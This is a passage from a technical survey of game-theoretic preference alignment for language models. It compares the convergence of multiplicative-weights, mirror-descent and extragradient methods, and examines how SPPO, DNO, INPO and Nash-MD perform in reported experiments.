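where the sum runs over the T rounds. The sum equals T · P(y ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the average of the T policies. Dividing by T gives

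Regret / T = max over y of P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2,

which is half the duality gap of π̄. If regret grows more slowly than T, the gap of the average shrinks to zero.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is multiplicative weights:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The step size η determines how fast the probabilities change. With the best fixed step size for T rounds and N responses, regret is at most √(T log N / 2), so the average strategy has a gap of at most √(2 log N / T). About 22,000 rounds are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 with three responses, and about 83,000 with 64.

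Swamy and colleagues call their general method SPO, for self-play preference optimization. In practice, it sets the reward for each sampled response to the share of the model's other recent responses that it beats, then applies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the model's responses change during training, a response that wins easily early on may get a low reward later.

### Why the last policy circles

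These are some of the policies that multiplicative weights produces for the running example, starting from equal weights with η = 5. The equilibrium is (0.29, 0.57, 0.14).

| Step | a | b | c | Gap of this policy | Gap of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
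| 17 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

At first c gains probability because it does best against the uniform policy. Then b gains because it beats c, a gains because it beats b, and c gains again because it beats a. After 21 steps, the current policy returns c 87% of the time, while the average of all 21 policies is (0.30, 0.50, 0.20).

The policy also moves away from the equilibrium at every step. Let π* be the equilibrium and m_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 the margin of y over the current policy. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over π* gives

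KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − η Σ π*(y) m_t(y) + log Σ π_t(y) exp(η m_t(y)).

The middle term is zero here because π* uses all three responses, so each wins exactly half the time against it. The last term is positive unless every margin is zero, because the margins average to zero under π_t and the exponential function is convex, which puts the average of exp(η m_t) above 1.

Smaller step sizes slow the policy's drift away from the equilibrium but don't stop it. With η = 1, one cycle near the equilibrium takes about 59 iterations and leaves the policy about 40% further away.

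Swamy and colleagues saw this circling with a simulated four-legged robot walking on a flat surface. A run lost to any run that ended slightly further around the circle, so the preferences were cyclic. The equilibrium spreads the end points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end point kept moving around the circle, so it covered all directions only on average.

Circling is a problem only when the equilibrium is mixed. If there is a Condorcet winner, the middle term in the formula is negative, and with small enough steps it outweighs the last term. For example, when d joins a, b and c, the probability of d rises at every step if η is at most 0.2, even though d wins only 52% of the time. Convergence is slow, because near the end the other probabilities shrink by only 0.4% per step. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average converges faster, at a rate of about 1/T, when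 the winner's margins are at least as large as every margin among the other responses. d doesn't meet that condition, because c beats a by a much larger margin.

### An urn that does the same thing

Brandl and Brandt describe a voting procedure that circles in the same way. An urn contains many balls, each labeled with a response. In each round, someone draws two balls at random, and a randomly chosen voter picks the response they prefer. The losing ball gets the winner's label, and both go back into the urn. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label, so no response disappears for good.

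If π is the current mix of labels, the number of balls labeled y changes on average by 4 π(y) m(y) per vote, where m(y) is the margin of y over a ball drawn from the urn. A small multiplicative-weights step moves the mix in the same direction. With 1,000 balls in the urn, each vote acts like a multiplicative-weights update with η = 0.004 plus random noise, and one cycle close to the equilibrium for a, b and c would take about 15,000 votes.

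Brandl and Brandt prove that over many rounds the shares of winning responses come close to a maximal lottery, provided the urn is large and random relabeling is rare. The process doesn't require estimating win probabilities or solving a game, and voters can join or leave along the way. But as with multiplicative weights, the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, and the urn may contain mostly one response at any given moment.

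### What averaging costs a language model

To play the average of T language models, a system picks one of the T saved versions at random and generates the whole response with it. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't give the same policy, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights. Each response requires running only one version, but all T have to be available. At two bytes per parameter, one version of an 8-billion-parameter model occupies about 16 gigabytes, so a thousand versions occupy about 16 terabytes.

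One alternative is to train a new model to imitate samples from the mixture, which takes an extra training run. Munos and colleagues describe an approximation that takes less compute, called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent uses a moving average of the past weights. Most researchers instead look for updates whose last iterate converges.

### A pull toward the reference model

One remedy is to pull the policy toward the reference model before each update. The pulled-back policy is

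π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

and the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The target is now the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of weight β. The pull shrinks the distance to that equilibrium in proportion to η, while the outward drift is proportional to η², so the pull exceeds the drift when the step size η is small enough. In the running example with β = 0.01 and a uniform reference model, the last iterate converges near the penalized equilibrium as long as η is below about 1.7.

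Munos and colleagues change one detail of this update, and the resulting method, Nash-MD, is simpler to analyze. The opponent is also the pulled-back policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

If π*_β is the penalized equilibrium, each step satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + 2η².

Later papers describe the resulting rate differently. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, say that Nash-MD converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, list both a linear rate with an added constant and a rate of 1/T. The inequality accounts for both descriptions. With a constant step size, the bound falls geometrically, but only until it reaches a floor of 2η/β. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.01 the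 floor is 0.2. To get below any floor, the step size has to shrink, and with η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)) Munos and colleagues obtain

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

Nash-MD's last iterate is guaranteed to converge to the penalized equilibrium at a rate of 1/T. In simulations with ten responses, Zhou and colleagues found that Nash-MD with a constant step size improved geometrically and then stalled.

Zhou and colleagues give no rate for Nash-MD in the original game because the theorem bounds the divergence in only one direction, but that direction is enough to derive a slow rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities in π_T and π*_β differ by at most √(2 KL) in total, and their gaps in the original game differ by at most the same amount. With a uniform reference model, π*_β has a gap of at most 2β log N. Setting β = δ/(4 log N) then guarantees a gap of at most δ after about 1,024 (log N)²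 / δ⁴ steps.

### Replying to the next policy

The plain update drifts outward because it replies to a policy that is already out of date. Suppose the update could reply to the policy it is about to produce:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

The same calculation as before now gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − η [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2] − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

An equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy, so the bracket is never negative. The divergence falls at every step by at least KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t), and it stops falling only at an equilibrium. The formula can't be applied directly because π_{t+1} appears on both sides. Three methods get around this.

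**Moving the reference model.** The formula is also the condition for a penalized equilibrium with π_t as the reference model and β = 1/η. A learner can therefore solve the penalized game, make its solution the new reference model, and repeat. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and calls the reference policy a magnet. In the running example with β = 0.1, the divergence from the true equilibrium starts at 0.143 for the uniform policy and falls to 0.061, 0.027 and 0.013 over the first three rounds. A fixed reference model would leave it at 0.061.

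To solve each penalized game, MPO takes many smaller steps:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ [π_k(y) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_k))]^(1/(1+ηβ)).

Each step multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1/(1 + ηβ), provided η is at most β/L², where L measures how strongly win rates respond to a change in the policy. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but their theorem gives no rate for this convergence. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list MPO as needing about 1/δ² steps to reach a gap of δ. A fixed reference model and a weak penalty would give that figure, because a gap of δ requires β proportional to δ, the condition on η then makes ηβ proportional to δ², and the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηβ).

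Optimistic multiplicative weights, the update that Nash Mirror Descent applies to sampled candidates, uses each round's win rates twice, the second time as a guess at the next round's win rates. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) adapts it to language models as ONPO. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, a judge picks the winners, and ONPO uses the same comparisons for both updates. Zhou and colleagues state that ONPO needs about 1/δ steps to reach a gap of δ. That rate applies to the average policy, although ONPO returns the last one.

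**Taking a trial step.** The extragradient method first makes the plain update to see where it leads, then goes back and makes the real update against the trial policy. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines this with the pull toward the reference model:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1/2})).

They prove that the last iterate approaches the penalized equilibrium at a linear rate:

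KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π*_β ‖ π₀).

Unlike Nash-MD's bound, this one has no floor when the win rates are exact.

Both kinds of guess reverse the drift. Near the equilibrium of the running example, with η = 1 and no penalty, the plain update increases the distance to it by about 0.6% per step, while the optimistic and extragradient updates each reduce it by about 0.6%. The extragradient method needs two sets of win rates per step, and the optimistic method needs only one.

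### The rates compared

The table gives the number of steps that guarantee a duality gap of δ in the original game, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of responses. SPPO is another self-play method based on multiplicative weights.

| Method | Steps for a gap of δ | Which policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights (SPO, SPPO) | 1/δ² | average |
| INPO | 1/δ² | average |
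| ONPO | 1/δ | average |
| Nash-MD | 1/δ⁴ | last |
| MPO, fixed reference | 1/δ² | last |
| MPO, moving reference | converges, no rate | last |
| EGPO | 1/δ | last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ) after a burn-in, if some equilibrium uses every response | last |

The entry for INPO comes from Zhou and colleagues, who assume that no probability ever differs from the reference model's by a factor of more than e^(1/β). INPO's last iterate also converges to the penalized equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, but this result depends on a similar assumption that the policy stays close to the reference model throughout training.

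The omitted factors can matter more than the power of δ. EGPO's theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), so the number of steps also grows with N. For 64 responses and a gap of 0.01, its formula gives about 5 million steps, compared with 83,000 for the average of plain multiplicative weights. Much of this difference comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the effect of the preference matrix by N, although the matrix's largest entry, which is at most 1, would be enough. With that change, the limit on η becomes 1/(β + 3) and the number of steps drops to about 74,000. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO converged with a step size about twice the theorem's limit, which also suggests that the limit is too strict. EGPO's better rate gives it a larger advantage at higher precision. For a gap of 0.001, the tighter version needs about a million steps and plain averaging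 needs 8.3 million.

All these rates assume exact win rates. Zhou and colleagues also analyze noisy ones and find that the linear rate survives, but the divergence stops falling at about

4σ² log(3N) / β,

where σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. With three responses and β = 0.1, keeping this floor at 0.01 takes about 2,200 votes per response for every set of win rates. A smaller step size doesn't lower the floor in their bound.

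A neural network adds another source of error, because it can't set the probability of each response directly. Many methods define the next policy as the solution to an optimization problem, which training solves only approximately. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each half of EGPO's update as one gradient step on a squared loss. For two responses y and y', the loss compares the change in their log-odds from the reference model with the difference between their win rates, divided by β. If each response has its own parameter and the pairs come from a uniform distribution, the gradient step reproduces the update exactly. In a real network the match is only approximate, since changing one response's probability changes others too.

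Chen and colleagues tested how much the inner problem matters, using artificial preference matrices with 10 or 100 responses. With ten gradient steps per inner problem, SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge, even after an extensive search over settings, and they took 3 to 10 times as long as the single-step methods. More inner steps might have helped, but would have made them even slower.

### Converging without a penalty

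EGPO reaches the original equilibrium only by weakening the penalty as the target gap shrinks. Chen and colleagues show that optimistic multiplicative weights can converge to an equilibrium of the original game without a penalty. The last iterate converges linearly after a burn-in period if at least one equilibrium gives every response a positive probability and η times the largest margin is below 1/2.

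The burn-in can be long because a response in the equilibrium's support may have become very rare. Its log-probability grows at a rate proportional to its margin over the current policy. With η = 1, a response with a probability of one in a million and a margin of 0.02 takes about 700 steps to become common again.

The speed after the burn-in depends on ε, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. An earlier analysis by Wei and colleagues, which also assumed a unique equilibrium, gave a rate proportional to N^(−3/ε). In the running example ε is 1/7, so that factor is 3^(−21), or about 10^(−10). The new rate is proportional to ε³, which is about 0.003, but it is still pessimistic. Ignoring unspecified constants, the theorem guarantees that the divergence falls by about 0.02% per step at η = 1, after a burn-in of more than a million steps. Near the equilibrium,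 it actually falls by about 1.2% per step. Chen and colleagues say that neither bound is tight.

The assumption that the equilibrium uses every response is a more serious limitation. It fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since the only equilibrium then puts all its probability on that winner. It also fails if the sample contains even one response like the copy of c with a typo, which the equilibrium never uses. With an even number of candidates, such as 64, it holds only by coincidence, because equilibria normally use an odd number of responses.

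Preference matrices with infinitely many equilibria are exceptional by Brandl's theorem, although Chen and colleagues motivate their result by saying that preference matrices typically have infinitely many. Their simulations mostly use matrices constructed to have many equilibria. On these matrices, optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly every time with 10 responses, while the penalized methods stalled at a gap determined by β. Chen and colleagues did not test optimistic multiplicative weights on a language model.

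When the assumption fails, the proof doesn't apply, but the method may still work. If there is a Condorcet winner, even plain multiplicative weights converges when the steps are small enough. Cases are harder when the equilibrium gives a response a small but nonzero probability.

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show how slowly optimistic multiplicative weights can converge. For any small enough positive number q, they construct a game with two actions per player in which the algorithm still has a large duality gap after 1/q rounds. The first player's losses against the opponent's first and second actions are 1/2 + q and 1/2 when playing the first action, and 0 and 1 when playing the second. At equilibrium, the first player uses the second action with probability about q.

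A preference game with four responses behaves the same way as this game, which isn't symmetric. Let each response be a pair (i, j), with i an action for the first player and j an action for the second, and let the margin of (i, j) over (i', j') be half of A(i', j) − A(i, j'), where A is the first player's loss. The margin is the sum of a term that depends on i and a term that depends on j. Starting from equal weights, the updates therefore change i and j independently, as two separate players would, but with half the step size. This preference game satisfies the assumption of Chen and colleagues because one of its equilibria uses all four responses, the rarest about q/2 of the time. The two results are compatible because the burn-in gets longer and the linear rate gets slower as ε shrinks, and no bound that doesn't depend on ε could hold for every game.

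Cai and colleagues trace the slowness to a lack of forgetting. Under multiplicative weights, the log-odds between two responses depend on the sum of all their past margins. In the hard game, the first action accumulates such a large total margin early on that the policy keeps choosing it long after it stops being the better one. With q = 0.01, the probability of the second action fell as low as e^(−50), and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

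Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which adjusts the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms, doesn't have this problem. Its last iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game. But each step has to project the result back onto valid probabilities, which Zhou and colleagues consider intractable for a neural network.

Pulling the policy toward the reference model also multiplies the weight of every past margin by 1 − ηβ at each step. With η = β = 0.1, a margin loses half its weight after 69 steps. This helps explain why the guarantee for optimistic multiplicative weights depends on how small a response's equilibrium probability is, while EGPO's guarantee doesn't.

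## Training language models toward the equilibrium: methods and results

The multiplicative-weights update requires each response's exact win rate, P(y ≻ π_t), and the number Z that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute these for a language model, because both are sums over every possible response. The training methods Nash-MD, SPPO, DNO and INPO estimate the sums from samples or avoid them. Models trained with these methods do much better on benchmarks. But a benchmark compares a model with a fixed opponent, and a policy can beat one opponent easily and still be far from equilibrium.

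### Nash-MD: one opponent response at a time

In Nash-MD, the model being trained plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model. If the trained model writes y and the mixture writes y', Munos and colleagues adjust the trained model's weights in the direction

∇ log π(y) · [ P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Moving along the gradient ∇ log π(y) makes y more likely, so y gains probability when the bracket is positive. The last term is the KL penalty. Subtracting 1/2 makes the adjustments less noisy without changing their average.

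Training uses one sampled opponent response instead of averaging over all of them. In the running example, suppose the current model has written a, and the opponent returns a, b and c equally often. Then P(a ≻ y') − 1/2 is 0, 0.1 or −0.4 when y' is a, b or c, respectively. The average is −0.1, which matches a's win rate of 0.4 against the uniform policy and should lower a's probability, but a single draw of b raises it.

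Nash-MD's convergence proof assumes exact win rates. It also reduces the reference model's share of the mixture over time, as 2/(t + 2), while the experiments keep that share fixed. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, note that normalizing a mixture over whole responses takes too much computation, so the implementation mixes the two models one token at a time. This only approximates the intended mixture and gives a somewhat different distribution.

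Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarization, varying the starting model's share in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing against the starting model). Google's PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries. The model trained with a share of 0.125 did best, beating the self-play model 59% of the time and the model trained only against the starting model 84% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not tune the settings for each method, and they present the experiment as a demonstration, not as evidence that Nash-MD is better than RLHF. In a later test on a small model, Hosseini and colleagues got better results from Best-of-Nash selection than from Nash-MD training.

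### SPPO: regression on estimated win rates

SPPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates the win rates explicitly. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update gives

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares them. A response's average win probability over these five, P̂(y ≻ π_t), replaces the true win rate, and the constant η/2 replaces log Z. Training then minimizes

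[ log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η ( P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) ]².

A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less often should become less likely. DPO sets a target only for the difference between two responses, so it can meet that target by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely. Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO avoids this by giving each response its own target.

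Replacing log Z with η/2 is accurate when η is small, because the average win rate of a policy's own responses against that policy is 1/2. But the experiments set η to 1,000. In the running example, starting from equal weights, c wins 57% of the time, so its target probability is about e^67 times its current probability of 1/3, which can at most triple. A long text has more room to grow because it starts with a tiny probability, but with targets this extreme, how far the model moves probably depends more on when training stops than on the formula.

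The theorem for SPPO covers the average of the policies and assumes that η is of order 1/√T and that each regression is solved exactly. Wu and colleagues use the last policy after three rounds. Even for the average, three rounds would be too few to guarantee anything, because the multiplicative-weights bound on the duality gap, √(2 log N / T), is about 1.7 with N = 64 responses and T = 3, and the gap can't exceed 1.

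They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 60,000 prompts, using the small preference model PairRM, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with those of the model being tested. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers, was 17.1%.

| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
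|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% |

SPPO leads DPO by 6 points after three rounds, but the DPO run may have been a weak baseline. Snorkel AI's earlier model, trained from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO and the same preference model, scored 26.4%. Estimating the win rate from two responses instead of five made little difference to SPPO, which still scored 28.3%.

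### DNO: from win rates to scores

Subtracting the logarithmic update for one response from that for another cancels Z:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) − log( π_{t+1}(y') / π_t(y') ) = η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) ].

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to train on pairs of responses. Each response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, and the model learns to predict from its own probabilities which response has the higher reward. With exact updates, the average policy converges to equilibrium.

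The implemented version is simpler. The current model writes several responses to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo adds one more, then scores all the responses against a list of criteria. Pairs with a large difference in score are used in a DPO update, which raises the probability of the higher-scoring response relative to the other.

In the exact loss, the target probability that the better response wins is at most σ(1), or about 0.73, because win rates can differ by at most 1. DPO instead treats the better response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues justify this approximation by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with large reward differences.

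The other approximation matters more for the game. Unlike its win rate, a response's score against fixed criteria mostly stays the same as the current policy changes. Scoring a, b and c also puts them on a single scale, so they can't form a cycle. The practical method is therefore close to maximizing a reward that a judge computes for each round's new responses.

Training this way raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. The opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, which had also scored the training responses and written some of them.

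### INPO: no win-rate estimates

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates at all. As in Nash-MD, they first pull the current policy toward the reference model, which gives π̃_t. For two responses, define

h(y, y') = log( π(y) / π(y') ) − log( π̃_t(y) / π̃_t(y') ),

the change in the log-odds of y over y'. The next policy should have h(y, y') = η [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) ]. INPO draws two responses from the current policy, gets a single vote on them, and minimizes

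[ h(winner, loser) − η/2 ]².

This works because the regression averages over opponents. For a given pair, the average target for h(y, y') is η(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2). But h must be a difference between one number for y and one for y', so it can't match the targets for every pair in a cycle. When the pairs come from π_t, the best fit gives each response the average of its targets against all opponents, which is η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2). Under the uniform policy, for example, a's targets against a, b and c are 0, 0.1η and −0.4η, which average to −0.1η, the value of η(P(a ≻ π_t) − 1/2).

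The argument requires both responses to come from the current policy and each response to be named the winner as often as people prefer it. Hu, Bai and colleagues point out in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) that most implementations instead always name the higher-scoring response the winner. In the running example, a would then always beat b, b would always beat c, and c would always beat a. The method would solve a different game, whose equilibrium returns each response a third of the time.

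INPO's convergence guarantees assume that each round of training finds the exact minimum. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes policies defined by parameters, which is closer to real training. It proves that the last policy converges for a simple self-play method equivalent to online IPO, but it also finds that the method may be unstable. The paper adds an outer loop to reduce this instability and applies the resulting method, Nash Prox, to language models.

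Starting from a model based on Llama-3-8B, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the online RLHF methods they compared it with.

### An independent test of DNO

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They ran the experiments in 2024 on two small open models, with GPT-4o as the teacher. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and one response of its own from 0 to 6. Each training pair combined a preferred response scoring at least 5 with a rejected one scoring at least 2 points lower. Later rounds also reused some pairs from earlier ones.

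On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3% over the three rounds. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 9.9%, 13.6% and 18.4%. The average answer also grew longer, from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from about 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral.

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure, using Llama in a separate set of runs:

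| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the teacher scored higher | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No reused pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change to the full procedure lowered the length-controlled win rate by about 6 to 9 points. The run without reused pairs started from a different checkpoint, and compared with a matched run, the drop was 9.9 points. But without the length adjustment, three of the four win rates were within a point of the full procedure's. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on that adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues had not validated for answers this long.

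Small implementation differences may matter as much as the removed parts. Another set of runs, with its own scripts and a cap on training steps, reached only 37.7% with the same minimum score difference of 2.

The teacher's responses probably account for much of the gain. Without them, the model lost 6.9 of the 12.2 points it had gained over its starting score. A test of the number of responses also supports this. With only one response from the model per prompt, every training pair compared that response with GPT-4o's, and none compared two of the model's own. The model still reached 44.9%, slightly more than with five responses.

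GPT-4o may also prefer answers that resemble its own. Tsai and colleagues cite a study that found this bias to be strong when the same model generates training data and judges the results. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer reduced the 8B model's gain from 13.6 points to 8.4. The smaller gain could reflect less accurate scoring or less training toward GPT-4o's preferences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's responses, because the researchers didn't record which model wrote them in those runs.

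### Comparisons with online DPO

To show that the game helps, a study has to compare it with a method that also collects fresh responses each round but doesn't aim for an equilibrium, such as online DPO. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO and SPPO, but tuned them so little that both finished below the starting model, and they draw no conclusions from those runs.

Nan and colleagues compared INPO with XPO, a version of online DPO that encourages exploration, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each model three times, using the same prompts and number of rounds. INPO averaged 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 50.8% on Arena-Hard, while XPO averaged 47.1% and 45.3%. These results favor INPO, although the two methods used different amounts of computation, and the researchers tried four step sizes for INPO but report only one setting for XPO.

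Across their training runs, the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval score ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points. If single runs of DNO vary as much, a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance, and even some of the 6-point losses could be.

Hu and colleagues isolated one feature of self-play more cleanly. They trained two open image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with a method based on INPO. Each update keeps the new model close to a blend of the original model and the previous round's model. If the original gets all the weight, the method is online DPO. Equal weights worked best overall on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

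On three sets of prompts, the SDXL model trained this way beat the original about 77% of the time, compared with 72% to 75% for online DPO. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method led online DPO by 1.5 to 3.7 points. However, giving the original model less weight also lets the new model move further from it, so online DPO with a weaker penalty might have produced some of the same gain.

Hu and colleagues kept DPO's loss because INPO's squared loss did worse, with a win rate of 54.8% compared with 60.3% for DPO's loss on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. This fits their argument about votes, since their training data did not follow INPO's assumptions. For each prompt, five automatic scorers ranked eight images, and the images with the best and worst average ranks became the preferred and rejected examples. The same five scorers judged the results, so the win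 rates measure how well the models learned the scorers' preferences, not whether people liked the images more.

### Benchmark win rates and the duality gap

In the running example, a policy that always returns c has a duality gap of 0.4. On a benchmark that always used a as the opponent, that policy would still have a win rate of 90%, while the equilibrium would have only 50%.

A low win rate shows that a policy is far from equilibrium. In the game without a penalty, a policy that wins a share w of its comparisons, where w is below one half, has a gap of at least 1 − 2w. With the unadjusted win rates of Tsai and colleagues, training lowered this bound from 0.89 to 0.63 for Mistral and from 0.29 to 0.03 for Llama. The actual gaps could be much larger, because another opponent might beat these models more often than GPT-4o does. Once a model wins half its comparisons, a higher score on the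 same benchmark gives no more information about the gap.

Comparing trained models with one another provides more opponents. The summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues compared 14 models in every pairing, which makes a preference matrix of policies. These are four of them:

| Model | Win rate against the starting model | Strongest opponent's win rate | Duality gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|
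| RLHF | 99.0% | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| Nash-MD, reference share 0.125 | 98.2% | 47.0% | 0 |
| Trained only against the starting model | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.70 |

RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model, but it lost to Nash-MD 60% of the time. Nash-MD beat all 13 other models, so it is the Condorcet winner in this group, though a model outside the group might still beat it. The model trained only against the starting model had a lower win rate against it than any other trained model did, possibly because it soon won nearly every comparison and had little left to learn from. The pairwise results also contain a cycle in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat the average policy from one Nash-EMA run, and that policy beat RLHF. Each won only about 51% of the time, so the cycle could easily be noise, and it doesn't change which model is the Condorcet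 winner.

Beating the previous version is weaker evidence of progress toward equilibrium. Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact update always does so, with

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) / η.

But a policy that is going in circles can also beat its predecessor at every step. In the run of multiplicative weights on a, b and c, each policy beat the one before it, yet the policy at step 21 won only about 36% of the time against the one at step 7. A better check is to compare the final model with every earlier version. Wu and colleagues compared their models in all pairings, with PairRM as the judge, and found that newer versions beat older ones for SPPO, DPO and IPO. This is some evidence against circling, but circling may take more than three rounds to appear.

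In the same comparison, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model, so SPPO's last policy was not an equilibrium of the game it was trained on, in which PairRM determines the payoffs. SPPO did better on AlpacaEval, however, and Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. If so, moving closer to that equilibrium could have lowered the model's scores from other judges.

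Many of these experiments also can't show how the methods handle cyclic preferences, because they used scores or ranks, which can't form a cycle. Nan and colleagues took votes from a reward model, practical DNO used scores, and the image experiments used average ranks. Tsai and colleagues also never evaluated the mixture of models from all rounds, the only policy that DNO's convergence theorem covers.

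Zhou and colleagues could measure the duality gap directly, including for neural-network policies, because their simulated games were small enough to list every response. For a full-sized language model, the closest substitute would be to freeze the trained model and train a second one to beat it, using the same judge. If the second model won 70% of the time, the first would have a gap of at least 0.4. If it won only half the time, the gap might be small, or the second model might have failed to find winning responses. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) adds more opponents during training, which may make such weaknesses easier to find.

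## Games for uncertain preferences, turn-taking and several players

The preference game assumes that the win probabilities are correct, that both players choose at the same time and that each offers a single response. Several recent papers each change one of these assumptions to fix a weakness of the equilibrium.

### When the win probabilities may be wrong

Suppose the 60% win of a over b in the running example comes from 100 votes. The margin is then only two standard errors from zero, so a and b could really be tied, and in that case the equilibrium would never return c. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, guard against such errors by letting the opponent choose the preference matrix as well as a policy. The objective is

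max over π of min over π' and P of J(π, π'; P),

where J is the payoff with KL penalties and P can be any matrix close enough to the estimated one. To measure closeness, they treat each win probability as a biased coin, take the KL divergence of the new coin from the estimated one, and add up the divergences over all pairs. The total can't exceed a budget ρ.

Turning a's win over b into a tie uses 0.020 of the budget, compared with 0.087 for b's win over c and 0.511 for c's win over a. With a budget of 0.02, the opponent can nearly erase the smallest margin, but not the other two. Without the penalties on the policies, the ordinary equilibrium could then win as little as 44.4% of the time. The best policy for this budget returns a, b and c about 25%, 57% and 18% of the time, and guarantees a win rate of at least 45.9%. As in the ordinary game, no policy can guarantee more than half.

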